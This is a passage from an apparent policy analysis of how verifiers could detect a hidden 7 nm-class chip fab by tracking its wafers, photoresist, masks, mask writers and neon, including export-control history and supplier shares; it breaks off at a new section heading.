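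Telling wafers for advanced logic from those for mature chips is harder, because both may be epitaxial and they differ in their tolerances. NSIG lists flatness, metal contamination and even epitaxial thickness as key measures, but does not publish the limits it meets. Sellers seem to distinguish the grades. According to TrendForce, Shin-Etsu, SUMCO and GlobalWafers raised prices in May 2026 by 5 to 8 percent for standard 300 mm wafers and by 18 to 22 percent for high-end wafers for AI and high-performance computing. A verifier with access to those firms' order books could probably identify the customers buying high-end wafers.

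The reference fab might not need the highest-quality wafers. SEMI's wafer group links the rising demands on quality to processes below 3 nm, and the fab's 7 nm-class process is several generations older. It could probably use wafers that many less advanced logic plants also buy.

Imports might narrow the search further if Chinese makers could not supply good enough wafers. An unnamed Chinese chip executive, whom CNews quotes from Nikkei Asia, says that local wafers largely meet the needs of mature chips, but firms pursuing more advanced chips still need foreign suppliers. Park Jae-geun, a semiconductor engineer at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that leading chipmakers such as TSMC are unlikely to use Chinese wafers for advanced mass production. NSIG concedes that it trails the top five in number of customer-approved products, technical experience and cost, and it is still developing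 a high-specification wafer for powerful logic chips. But TSMC can buy from the best suppliers in the world, while a secret fab could accept a somewhat lower yield and buy a few hundred more wafers a month to compensate.

A hidden fab's first wafer orders might reveal more than the amount it buys. Chipmakers test a new supplier's wafers at length before they rely on them. NSIG's new plant in Taiyuan added 22 customers and 42 products in volume production in the first half of 2026, so the company must be able to tell new customers from old ones. An unknown buyer asking for samples of advanced logic wafers would stand out in its records. But a hidden fab that copied SMIC's process could also copy its wafer specification and order an already approved product through SMIC. The wafer maker would then see only a slightly larger order from an existing customer.

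## Photoresists: few suppliers, small volumes

Chinese firms make about half of the 300 mm wafers China uses, by David Dai's estimate, but hardly any of the photoresist for the finest layers of its chips. A few companies, most of them Japanese, sell that resist, so a verifier who could read their order books would see almost every sale. However, the reference fab might need only a few litres a day, which a buyer could easily hide in a larger order.

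### Ingredients and grades

In the most common kind of advanced resist, a polymer resin forms the film, a photoacid generator reacts to light, and a solvent keeps the mixture liquid enough to spread. The solvent evaporates while the wafer is spun and then baked on a hot plate. Chemical groups along the resin's molecules keep the remaining film from dissolving in the developer. Light from the scanner splits the photoacid generator, which releases acid. During a second bake, each acid molecule removes one blocking group after another. This process, called chemical amplification, allows a little light to make a lot of resin soluble.

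Light has to reach the bottom of the resist film, so the resin must be nearly transparent at the scanner's wavelength. The resins in g-line and i-line resists, which suit older scanners with mercury lamps, absorb too much 248-nanometre light for a KrF scanner. KrF resins contain benzene rings, which absorb strongly at 193 nanometres, so ArF resists use a different family of polymers. ArF resist comes in dry and immersion grades, because a resist that touches water must not leak acid into it or hold on to droplets. An order for the immersion grade suggests the buyer has an immersion scanner.

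EUV resists have to work with far fewer photons, because each EUV photon carries about fourteen times the energy of an ArF photon. Amplification makes up for some of the shortage, but the acid spreads sideways and blurs very small features, as Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* explains. Metal-oxide resists use small tin-based building blocks instead of polymers and acid. Inpria, which developed them and now belongs to the Japanese firm JSR, says they absorb EUV light about five times as efficiently as polymer resists.

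The uses in the table come mostly from Founder Securities. The last column is 100 percent minus Chinese makers' reported share of their home market. Founder Securities cites the China Electronics Materials Industry Association for those shares. For g-line and i-line, the column also draws on a higher estimate of the Chinese share from 中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026).

| Grade | Light | Typical use | Chinese demand met by foreign firms |
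|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | Power chips and LEDs; about 20 layers of a 130–90 nm logic chip | Roughly 70–80% |
| KrF | 248 nm | 25–30 layers of 65–16 nm logic; more than half the layers of recent DRAM; the main grade for 3D flash memory | About 97% |
| ArF, dry | 193 nm | About a quarter of the layers of recent DRAM | Over 99%, both ArF grades together |
| ArF, immersion | 193 nm, through water | A few layers of 40 nm logic, more than 35 at 7 nm; about a quarter of the layers of recent DRAM | |
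| EUV, chemically amplified | 13.5 nm | The finest layers at leading fabs outside China | |
| EUV, metal oxide | 13.5 nm | Selected layers of Samsung's and SK hynix's next DRAM, reportedly | |

Press reports often pair KrF resist with 110–180 nm chips and ArF resist with 7–65 nm chips. That pairing holds only for the finest layers of each generation. It could mislead a verifier, because the reference fab would coat more wafers a month with the older grades than with immersion resist. Memory makers also buy immersion resist, so an order for it does not by itself show that the buyer is making AI chips.

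### Who sells it

The largest supplier is Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), followed by JSR, which has about a quarter of the world market, and Shin-Etsu Chemical, which also makes wafers. All three are Japanese, as is Fujifilm's electronic materials business. DuPont is the main American supplier. The four Japanese firms had a combined share of 72.5 percent in 2021, according to the research firm ResearchInChina, cited by 自由財經, the business site of Taiwan's Liberty Times. Tom's Hardware puts the share of all Japanese companies at roughly 80 percent today, and 中财网 reports that they hold 76 percent of the Chinese market.

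Estimates for individual grades are less consistent. Tom's Hardware attributes nearly 85 percent of EUV resist volume to TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times puts Japan's share at 95 percent, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). Both could be right if other Japanese firms make most of the remainder. But Commercial Times also says Shin-Etsu and TOK hold about 80 percent of "the global market", which cannot mean all photoresist if JSR has a quarter of it. The figure might cover only ArF, the grade the newspaper was discussing.

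The number of firms matters more to a verifier than their exact shares. Five companies probably supply most of the immersion resist that a 7 nm fab could buy, so the verifier would know whom to ask, but a missing or dishonest report from any one of them would leave a serious gap. For wafers, the verifier would have to examine the books of several large Chinese makers. The verifier could also look at the suppliers of resist ingredients. Chinese resist makers still import most of their resins, photosensitive agents and solvents, according to Founder Securities, so a state that tried to mix its own resist in secret might have to buy these abroad.

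How quickly a resist shortage disrupts a fab is less clear. When Shin-Etsu paused deliveries to China in 2021, citing production constraints, SMIC's efficiency reportedly fell by 20 percent and the flash memory maker Yangtze Memory delayed shipments. This account comes from a pseudonymous Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Since resist keeps for only months, a hidden fab would probably have to order repeatedly.

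### Matching a resist to a process

A chipmaker usually cannot start production with an advanced resist straight from a catalogue, because the formula has to suit the light dose the scanner delivers, the plasma that the patterned resist must later withstand, and the films above and below it. The supplier sends a sample, the fab coats and patterns test wafers with it and measures the results, and the supplier adjusts the formula. Each new node takes hundreds of these cycles, according to Tom's Hardware. JSR has been sending TSMC samples from Japan, the United States and Belgium, and the round trip alone takes weeks. Customer testing and approval usually take two to three years, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*.

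By the end, the supplier knows which product the customer uses and probably for which layer. If a supplier tuned a product for the lowest wiring layers of SMIC's 7 nm process, few other fabs would have reason to buy it, and an order from an unfamiliar address would be suspicious. A hidden fab that developed its own process would leave an even longer record of samples, test results and correspondence, possibly starting years before its first chip.

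As with wafers, a fab that copied SMIC's process could avoid most of this by ordering approved products through SMIC. Its engineers would still have to adjust the resist to their own scanners and coating machines, but they might manage without the supplier's help. A fab can also adapt its process to the resist. Founder Securities reports that leading Chinese logic and memory makers are doing this with domestic resists, instead of waiting for resists that suit their processes. A secret fab that tolerated a lower yield could adapt its process to a resist that many fabs buy. The verifier would then learn little from the qualification record and would have to rely on quantities.

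### How many litres

Suppliers and chipmakers rarely publish how much resist a coating takes. The estimate here assumes 1 to 3 millilitres per 300 mm wafer, which a rough calculation suggests is on the high side. A dry film 100 nanometres thick over the whole wafer contains about 0.007 millilitres of material. If 5 percent of the liquid is solids (another assumption), a coating without any waste would need 0.14 millilitres. Real machines use several times more because most of the liquid flies off the spinning wafer, although wetting the surface with solvent first can reduce the amount needed.

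The exposure counts for the reference fab then give the following monthly volumes.

| | Coatings a month | Litres at 1 ml each | Litres at 3 ml each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fab, immersion ArF | 114,000 | 114 | 341 |
| Reference fab, all grades | 260,000 | 260 | 780 |
| Version with EUV, EUV resist only | 39,000 | 39 | 117 |
| Tenth-size fab, immersion ArF | 11,400 | 11 | 34 |
| Tenfold fab, immersion ArF | 1.1 million | 1,140 | 3,410 |

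Test wafers, repeated coatings and resist flushed through the pipes would raise these figures somewhat. If the reference fab bought its immersion resist in one-gallon bottles, it would need 30 to 90 a month. Its wafers would take up far more room, since 3,900 of them fill 156 standard 25-wafer shipping boxes. A fab a tenth the size would need three to nine bottles a month, which would fit in the boot of a car.

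Customs officers would be unlikely to find such a shipment by searching freight. Bottles of ArF and KrF resist look much alike, and an inspector would need a laboratory or a reliable label to tell them apart. Verifiers have a better chance of tracking resist from the factory. There are so few producers that an agreement could require each of them to record every bottle of immersion and EUV resist and report who received it. A secret buyer would then have to persuade a supplier to falsify its records, obtain the resist through an approved customer, or find a producer outside the system.

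The easiest route would be to divert resist from an approved customer. Patel and colleagues' forecast of 60,000 advanced wafers a month at SMIC implies about 2.1 million immersion coatings a month, if each wafer takes 35. If SMIC used 2 millilitres per coating and reported 2.11, the difference would supply the whole reference fab. Inspectors could read the dispensed amount from the coating machine's settings and might catch the discrepancy, but only if they trusted the machine's logs and knew how much resist the fab wasted. Small volumes therefore make resist easier to hide in a declared fab's accounts as well as in transit.

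EUV resist would be harder to disguise. China has no commercial EUV scanners, so no declared Chinese fab would order enough for production to hide the 39 to 117 litres a month that an EUV version of the undeclared fab would need. Researchers buy small amounts, and China introduced a testing standard for EUV resist in October 2025, but laboratories should not need regular deliveries on that scale. For the same reason, World Journal's *中對日兩用物項出口管制 分析：日或拿光阻劑當武器* (2026) quotes an analyst at the consultancy Gavekal Dragonomics who doubts that China has much need for the most advanced resists.

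### What Japan changed in 2025

Export licences could give a verifier more records, because an application normally names the buyer and the intended use. Whether Japan has begun to require them for ArF resist is disputed. Báo Mới reports that Japan amended its Export Trade Control Order in 2025 to require case-by-case licences for high-end resists, including ArF and EUV, and that reviews now take 90 days instead of 30. It also cites Li Yang, an analyst at Sinolink Securities, who says that about 110 Chinese semiconductor companies face closer scrutiny. 中财网 says that the change came in late 2025 and that reviews for i-line and KrF resist have slowed too. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* reports a claim by the investment firm Tiger Brokers that EUV resist prices rose more than 15 percent after Japan tightened its controls in April 2025.

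Reports that Japan had halted photoresist shipments to China spread in November 2025, during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. Asia Times traces them to unverified posts on Chinese social media, which claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped supplying resist. Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, and Mitsubishi Chemical makes a raw material for resist. Asia Times suspects that stock speculators were behind the rumor, and shares in one Chinese company, Anhui Guofeng, rose 46.5 percent in four trading days. Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* nevertheless cited Asia Times as reporting a complete suspension. Commercial Times reported that Shin-Etsu and TOK had paused ArF deliveries to some Chinese fabs, but also relayed a more ordinary explanation from industry sources,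 that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had rationed supplies to its smaller customers.

Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, said he knew of no such change to trade controls, according to a Reuters report relayed by 自由財經. The published rules support him. *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Export Trade* (2025), from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), lists peptide synthesizers, certain alloy and metal powders, and modules containing programmable logic chips as additions to the control order. The amendment also removed baby eels, which another law now covers. METI's slides of December 2025 go through the amendment item by item and include no change to resists. The slides also cover changes to bulk licences, which let an exporter make many shipments on one permit. Withdrawing those licences would be another way to impose case-by-case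 review, but the changes concern parts for defence equipment and sporting guns, and compounds of heavy hydrogen.

Part of the confusion may come from older rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the international regime whose lists Japan follows, covers resists made for wavelengths below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV resist but not ArF resist, which works at exactly 193. A licence requirement for EUV resist would therefore not be new, but one for all ArF resist would need a rule that METI does not appear to have published in 2025.

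Another source of confusion may be a general tightening that METI published on 9 April 2025 and that took effect on 9 October, since both dates fit the accounts of a change that year. Japan's "catch-all" controls require a licence for goods outside the control list if the exporter has reason to think the goods might help to develop weapons. The revision extended the conventional-weapons rules to cover exports to most countries, including China. Hsiao's *Japan to expand export controls on dual-use technologies from October 9* lists machine tools, integrated circuits, drones, radar, navigation and testing equipment among the goods affected, but not resist. METI also enlarged its list of foreign organisations requiring extra checks from 748 to 835. A company on the list can still buy, but the exporter must apply for a licence unless the goods are clearly not for weapons. Li's 110 firms might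 be Chinese names on that list, but this is a guess.

Most likely, Japan made no new rule for resist in 2025, and some sales slowed because exporters became more careful or had too little to sell. This is not certain, because METI can also instruct an individual exporter to apply for a licence without amending the published list. Japan has used resist as leverage before. In July 2019 it imposed licensing on exports of resist and two other materials to South Korea, and it lifted the restrictions only in March 2023. If there was no new rule in 2025, a verifier may find that METI holds few licence files on ArF resist, the grade that the reference fab would depend on most.

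### Plants outside Japan

Japanese export licences would cover only resist that leaves Japan, and production is spreading abroad. In April 2026, JSR set up a joint venture with two Taiwanese companies, Wah Lee Industrial and LCY Chemical, to build its first resist plant in Taiwan. The plant may open as early as 2028, and JSR will develop advanced resists there with TSMC. In Cheongju, South Korea, JSR expects to begin mass production of metal-oxide resist this year for Samsung and SK hynix. Its rivals TOK and Shin-Etsu already make resist in Taiwan, and TOK has announced another plant in South Korea. Shin-Etsu is also expanding production in Japan.

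Sales from these plants would appear in Taiwanese or South Korean customs data, and part of the paperwork would probably stay with the local company. A verifier who had an agreement only with Japan could miss a diversion from Yunlin or Cheongju. JSR's head office might still be able to produce the records, and the Japanese government has some influence over JSR because the state-backed fund Japan Investment Corporation bought it in 2024.

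A Japanese rule could help locate such plants. CISTEC's *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2025), a review by Japan's export-control information centre, describes a scheme that began in December 2024. A company must report to METI before it contracts to transfer certain manufacturing technologies to a foreign subsidiary, joint venture or contractor, and METI normally decides within 30 days whether to demand a licence application. According to 虎嗅网's *日本新增5项对华出口管制，中国产业界这次不怕了* (2026), the list of technologies includes photoresist. CISTEC's review gives only part of the list and does not mention photoresist there. If 虎嗅网 is right, METI should learn when a Japanese firm moves the manufacture of a resist abroad, though the reports would not show who later buys the resist.

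To follow those sales, a verifier would need access to company records in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and to DuPont's records in the United States. Getting access in Taiwan would be the most awkward, because China claims the island and would probably object to any agreement that treated the government in Taipei as a party.

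## Masks, mask blanks, pellicles and mask writers

A fab uses fresh resist on every wafer, but it can use the same mask on tens of thousands. Mask orders are therefore better evidence of how many chip designs a fab makes than of how many chips it makes. Masks might still help find a hidden fab, because the fab cannot print chips without a full set of them, and few companies supply the plates and machines that mask makers need.

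### From blank to finished mask

A mask starts as a blank, a square plate of very pure glass about 15 centimetres across. For DUV masks, the blank maker coats the glass with thin films that block light, or that let a little through with its waves reversed, which sharpens the edges of the printed image. Glass absorbs EUV light, so an EUV mask has to reflect it. An EUV blank is made of glass that hardly expands as it warms. The coating on it has 40 to 50 or more alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, according to the market study *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*.

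The mask shop covers the blank with resist and puts it in a writer, a machine that draws one layer's pattern with electron beams. Workers then develop the resist, etch the films beneath it, inspect the plate for errors and repair those they can. For EUV masks, Global Market Insights' *EUV Mask Inspection Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026) lists inspections of the blank, the patterned mask, the mask with its pellicle on, and the mask in the fab.

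The pellicle is a thin transparent film that the mask shop mounts on a frame a few millimetres from the pattern. Dust that lands on it stays out of focus and does not print. The reference fab would need this protection more than most because its 800-square-millimetre die nearly fills the area that a scanner exposes at once. Each mask therefore holds only one die, and one badly placed speck could ruin every chip on every wafer. A mask for phone chips holds several copies, so the same speck would ruin only one copy in each exposure.

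### How many masks, and how long each takes

Each exposure on a wafer normally needs its own mask, so the reference fab's DUV set has 80 to 116 masks, at least 35 of them for immersion scanners. The version of the fab with EUV needs about 68, including 12 EUV masks.

Older mask writers use a single electron beam to draw the pattern one small rectangle or triangle at a time. Writing time grows with the number of shapes, and advanced masks have many because engineers add tiny notches and extra lines to counteract blurring in the scanner. A complicated mask can take a day or more. Multi-beam writers split the electrons into hundreds of thousands of fine beams and switch each one on or off as the plate moves underneath. They sweep the whole plate whatever the pattern, so a complicated mask takes no longer than a simple one.

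IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company, sells a multi-beam writer for masks of the 32 to 10 nm generations that takes three to five hours a mask. Its newest design has 590,000 beams. *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) reports that this design takes less than a tenth as long as single-beam machines to write EUV masks of the 2 nm generation. All three work for IMS, so this is the maker's own comparison.

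The reference fab could manage without a multi-beam mask writer. An immersion scanner cannot print lines much narrower than 40 nanometres in one exposure, and those lines are four times as wide on the mask, or about 160 nanometres. A good single-beam writer can draw them, though slowly. A verifier who tracked only multi-beam writers could therefore miss the fab, as could one who tracked only EUV scanners.

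### Suppliers

Guanshi Technology (冠石科技), which recently entered the Chinese mask business, describes that business in detail in its reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The table's mask figures come from that reply. The figures for EUV blanks come from QYResearch's *EUV光罩基板的全球市場*, and those for writers from QYResearch's *電子束微影術(EBL)系統*. Most of the DUV blank makers' names come from MarketPublishers' *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*.

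| | Main suppliers | Combined share | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV blanks | Hoya, Shin-Etsu, AGC, S&S Tech | Mostly Japanese | Small share, weakest in ArF grades |
| EUV blanks | Hoya, AGC | About 94% | No commercial supplier |
| Pellicles | Mitsui Chemicals, Shin-Etsu | | Mask makers import most main materials |
| Electron-beam writers, including research machines | IMS, NuFlare, JEOL, Raith | About 94% for the top five | First commercial machines, mainly for research |
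| Masks sold to other firms | Toppan (now Tekscend), Photronics, DNP | 84% in 2023 | Mostly for 350–130 nm chips |

Sources disagree about who leads in EUV blanks. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers* puts AGC's market share above 59 percent, which would leave Hoya about a third. But HOYA's *Review of Operations* calls Hoya the primary supplier for the most advanced EUV processes and expects customers to add other suppliers only gradually. A photomask study sold by GII names AGC and Shin-Etsu as the main approved suppliers and omits Hoya. All three companies are Japanese, so a verifier could settle the question with help from Japan's government alone.

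Mask writer makers are spread more widely. IMS is Austrian, NuFlare and JEOL are Japanese, and Raith is German. According to Global Market Insights, IMS had more than 30 percent of sales in 2025, in a market that also includes machines for other uses. Its main rival in multi-beam writers is NuFlare. *Recent advancement and future plans on electron multi-beam mask writers* (Yasuda, Motosugi and colleagues, 2024) describes NuFlare's latest model, which has been on the market since 2023.

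### What China can make

Chinese firms supply about 10 percent of the semiconductor masks China needs, and about 3 percent of those for 28 nm and below, according to figures that Guanshi attributes to a Chinese industry association. These figures probably refer to masks that fabs buy. Guanshi also reports that SMIC, like TSMC and Samsung, makes most of its masks for chips below 28 nm in its own shop. Worldwide, fabs' own shops account for about 65 percent of the semiconductor mask business, according to *掩膜版：光刻蓝本乘风起，国产替代正当时* (Dongguan Securities, 东莞证券, 2026). SMIC must already have mask writers good enough for 7 nm, and if its shop made the masks for a secret fab, they would not appear in any mask maker's sales records.

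Independent mask makers are catching up. Dongguan Securities reports that a customer approved single 28 nm masks from Luxin in 2025 and that Luxin plans a line for 28 to 14 nm. Guanshi began building its plant in October 2023, received its first electron-beam writer in July 2024 and had a 40 nm line running by March 2025. It employed 125 people at the end of 2025. A state that did not want to involve SMIC might therefore be able to set up a separate mask shop within two years, and that shop would be much easier to hide than a fab.

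China is also acquiring blank makers. According to a Chinese broker's report, *光伏银浆龙头，拟收购 Blank Mask 资产* (2026), Japanese companies hold most of the Chinese market for blanks, especially for advanced ArF grades. In September 2025 the solar-materials company Fusion New Material announced that it would buy the blank business of South Korea's SK Enpulse (Tang, *China's Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material*, 2025). It completed the purchase in March 2026 for 298 million yuan (GMT8 Press, *Aggregate Materials*, 2026). This business's sales would not appear in Japanese records.

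Chinese mask writers are further behind. eHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) presents the Xizhi machine as the country's first commercial model, but it is for quantum chips and research. MarketPublishers' *Global Photomask Blank Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* reports that a Chinese direct-writing machine for the 90 nm generation has reached a customer. Such machines usually produce lines no finer than about 100 nm, according to a draft Hong Kong listing document (2026). That is probably too coarse for the small correction shapes on a 7 nm immersion mask.

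CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that Xizhi draws circuits straight onto the wafer, without a mask. The reference fab is too large to replace its masks this way. The pattern on a mask for its die covers 128 square centimetres, while a wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. Even at the speed of a fast multi-beam writer, which takes four hours per mask, writing one layer on one wafer would take about 22 hours. Replacing the fab's 114,000 monthly immersion exposures would take more than 3,000 such machines.

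### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement's list includes EUV blanks, many finished phase-shift masks for ArF scanners, and mask writers above a set precision, but not ordinary DUV blanks. In 2023, the Netherlands added its own controls on EUV pellicles and the equipment for making them.

These controls have had mixed results. Xizhi's developers told Hangzhou Daily that leading Chinese institutes had long been unable to buy comparable machines abroad, eHangzhou reports. Yet Guanshi took delivery of a writer for 28 nm masks in December 2025, and says its core equipment comes from the United States, Japan and Europe. This may be partly because American rules depend heavily on a list of named companies, as Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes. SMIC is on the list, but a new mask maker may not be, and a machine it buys lawfully could later draw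 masks for someone else.

### One design for two years

Suppose the reference fab makes a single chip design for two years, processing 78,000 wafers. Its mask shop also needs a mask set for the test chips that engineers use to get the process working, and has to redraw some masks after the first trial wafers. The estimate below assumes that the shop redraws half the set and spoils one blank in five. GII reports that fabs scrap up to a quarter of their EUV blanks when defect density is too high, so a fifth seems reasonable for DUV.

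Masks also wear out. Under 193-nanometre light, sulphate and ammonium residues can grow into crystals on the surface, which the shop has to clean off. Guanshi's research projects include reducing these residues and limiting how much cleaning changes line widths and the amount of light the mask transmits. Assuming that an immersion mask lasts for about 40,000 wafers and that the coarser masks last throughout, the fab needs a second copy of each immersion mask in two years.

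| Purpose | Masks | Blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Test chips | 80 | 100 |
| First set for the AI die | 80 | 100 |
| Corrected masks | 40 | 50 |
| Second copies of immersion masks | 35 | 44 |
| Total | 235 | 294 |

These 294 blanks weigh less than 100 kilograms. Even at 100,000 yuan each, a deliberately high guess, they would cost about 15 million yuan a year. The Chinese broker's report puts the domestic market for semiconductor blanks at 3.4 to 5.0 billion yuan, so the fab would account for less than half a percent of it.

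Blank purchases rise much more slowly than output. On the same assumptions, a fab a tenth the size would buy 250 blanks and one ten times the size about 1,080, so a hundredfold difference in output would change purchases only about fourfold. Consistent with this, Hoya attributes rising demand for EUV blanks partly to customers' growing number of designs. The timing of purchases might be more useful, because the mask shop would use about 250 of the reference fab's 294 blanks before volume production began. But a fab that copied both SMIC's process and one of its current designs could skip the test chips and corrections and would need only 144 blanks, which SMIC's mask shop could record as replacements for its own worn masks.

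Pellicle use follows output slightly better, because the shop usually has to fit a new pellicle after cleaning a mask. The reference fab would use about 210 pellicles in addition to the 235 on its new masks if it cleaned its immersion masks every 10,000 wafers. That is still a small order, and a verifier could not interpret it without knowing how often honest fabs clean their masks.

EUV blanks are easier to track. On the same assumptions, the fab's 12 EUV layers would need 42 masks, or 56 blanks if a quarter were scrapped. QYResearch values world sales of EUV blanks at about 259 million dollars in 2024. At GII's figure of 50,000 to 100,000 dollars for each scrapped blank, that is only 2,600 to 5,200 blanks, and nearly all go to a few well-known chipmakers. A Chinese customer ordering 28 a year would stand out as long as China has no declared EUV production.

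### Whether writers are the better point of control

For a DUV fab, mask writers are a better point of control than blanks. A state has few of them, their makers know where they installed them and usually service them, and each machine's log should list every plate it has drawn. Inspectors at a declared mask shop could compare that log with the blanks received and the masks on the shelves. They could also count the dies on each mask. One very large die per mask would suggest an AI chip or a server processor, and inspectors would need to see only the die's outline. That limit would matter to chip designers, who according to Guanshi already choose mask makers partly to protect their designs.

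The verifier needs access to the logs because the hidden fab could have a declared shop make its masks and would not need its own writer. A multi-beam machine taking four hours per plate could draw all 294 plates in 49 days, and a single-beam machine averaging eight hours would take 98 days. A declared shop could fit that work into two years of ordinary production, and a verifier who could see only sales of new writers would notice nothing unusual.

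A writer that the state already owns and moves to a hidden site is harder to detect. Service visits might not reveal it, because a state could train its own engineers and stock spare parts. In IMS's machines, the assembly that splits the beam lasts more than two and a half years on average, longer than the production run in this example. A verifier would need an inventory of existing writers from the first day of an agreement, including single-beam machines that mask shops have retired, since one missing machine could draw every mask the reference fab needs.

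## Neon, fluorine compounds and other process gases

Once production starts, a fab buys few new masks but keeps buying gas, because its lasers, etching tools and deposition tools use gas on every wafer. Most of these gases come from a few specialised plants. Conflict in Ukraine has twice caused neon shortages, and chipmakers' responses show how much a verifier could learn from neon orders.

### Laser gas

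DUV scanners use excimer lasers, in which an electric discharge excites a gas and atoms of argon (in ArF lasers) or krypton (in KrF lasers) briefly pair with fluorine atoms. Each pair gives off light as it breaks apart. About 96 percent of the gas is neon, according to *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis*, by Cacouris and Rausa, two employees of the laser maker Cymer. Neon atoms help the pairs form by carrying away spare energy, and they do not react with the fluorine. Cymer studied helium as a substitute and found that it made the lasers much less efficient.

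The laser's discharge leaves by-products that weaken the light, so the laser injects small amounts of fresh gas while it runs and occasionally empties and refills the whole chamber. The old gas still contains nearly all its neon, which is lost through the exhaust unless the fab recycles it. How much neon a laser needs therefore depends heavily on how its control software manages gas replacement.

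EUV light sources do not use neon, as Tom's Hardware's *Gigaphoton debuts neon recycling system with claimed 50% recovery rate* points out. They make light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and Roussilhe and colleagues report that the surrounding gas is very pure hydrogen. Neon orders therefore cannot show that a fab uses EUV. An EUV fab would probably still order neon, because the EUV version of the reference fab makes 56 of its 68 exposures per wafer with DUV. That version might buy about 30 percent less neon than the DUV-only version, but a verifier could easily mistake the drop for better recycling.

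Cymer's figures allow a rough estimate of neon use per laser. The company had about 2,500 lasers in service in 2015 and expected its conservation measures to save more than 70 million litres a year, or about 28,000 litres per laser. If that was about half of earlier use, each laser would still need roughly 28,000 litres a year.

A second estimate starts from world supply. *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts world output in 2017 at about 360 million litres of pure neon and lithography's share of demand at about three quarters, or 270 million litres. Cymer had the largest installed base of lithography lasers, so if one other company made nearly all the rest, there were fewer than 5,000 in total. Each therefore used at least about 54,000 litres that year on average, including gas that suppliers lost in mixing or put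 into storage.

If the reference fab had ten DUV scanners with excimer lasers, four of them immersion machines, it would need 23 to 45 cubic metres of neon a month, or 7 to 14 litres per wafer. That would fill three to seven large steel cylinders and amount to roughly 0.1% of world output in 2017.

### The shocks of 2014 and 2022

Neon makes up only 0.0018 percent of air, so extracting it is profitable only at very large air separation plants, most of which supply oxygen to steelworks. These plants produce a crude mixture of neon and helium. Other plants purify the neon, and gas companies then blend it with fluorine and either argon or krypton for lasers. In 2017 fewer than twenty plants in the world could purify neon. Ukraine had inherited plants for several of these steps from the Soviet steel industry, and it also purified crude neon from Russia.

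Ukraine supplied about 70 percent of chipmakers' neon when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, according to *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022), a US International Trade Commission briefing. JRC cites estimates of up to 90 percent. JRC also reports that the price of neon rose sixfold in about a day in 2014, and that the 2015 price was about 20 times the 2013 price.

Ukrainian export statistics show a smaller and later price rise. The average export price of rare gases was 52 dollars per cubic metre in 2013, 51 in 2014 and 174 in 2015, and it fell to 67 by 2017. These averages also cover krypton and xenon, and many buyers were probably paying prices fixed in long-term contracts. A verifier who watched only these statistics would have seen no price rise in 2014.

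Chipmakers adapted within months of the shortage becoming acute in May 2015:

| When | What laser makers offered or did |
|---|---|
| Within weeks | Cymer's temporary settings cut its lasers' gas use by about 30 percent, at some cost in efficiency |
| July 2015 | Cymer finished testing new control software on more than 40 machines in a dozen fabs; its rival Gigaphoton offered to approve new gas suppliers in as little as one month |
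| September 2015 | Cymer's software, which halved neon use in ArF lasers, became available to all chipmakers |
| December 2015 | Cymer announced a further version that it expected to cut ArF lasers' use by up to 75 percent |

Laser Focus World's *Gigaphoton launches "Neon Gas Rescue Program" to address shortage* (2015) reports the Gigaphoton offer and gives 6 to 12 months as the usual time to approve a supplier. DeCarlo and Goodman give a wider range, 3 to 18 months. The December figure is from Laser Focus World's *Cymer second-generation lithography lasers reduce neon consumption* (2015). Both laser makers were describing their own products, but JRC, drawing on a German government study, reports similar savings of 25 to 70 percent. Cacouris and Rausa credit this cooperation with avoiding a possible disruption of chip production.

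By 2022 Ukraine's share of the world's semiconductor-grade neon had fallen to about half. Two companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odessa, together made 45 to 54 percent of the world's supply, according to the South China Morning Post, and both stopped production after Russia invaded in February. Neon prices in China had already quadrupled in the first two months of the year, partly because China had shut steelworks to reduce air pollution for the Winter Olympics. Prices rose tenfold in March.

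Chipmakers were better prepared this time. Media estimates of their stocks ranged from one to twelve months' supply. According to Evertiq, the memory maker Micron said its neon came mainly from the European Union, the United States and Asia, and TrendForce predicted that stocks and other suppliers would keep fabs running in the short term. ASML reportedly got only 20 percent of its neon from the region. Fabs kept running, although neon stayed expensive.

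Neon recycling came later than new control software. Tom's Hardware reports that Cymer's ArF lasers were first approved to run on recycled neon at the end of 2023. Gigaphoton has since demonstrated a system that recovers 50 percent, and Kanken Techno, a Japanese environmental equipment company, claims more than 90 percent.

China gained the most as a producer. In 2017 it already had 43 percent of the world's crude neon plants and 52 percent of its neon purification plants, although plant counts are a poor measure of output. Between 2019 and 2021 it was the largest exporter of neon to South Korea. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that China's share of world supply could rise to 50 percent, and China has since added neon purification to more of its steel and petrochemical plants. Taiwan and South Korea have also built up their own production.

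### What neon orders could show

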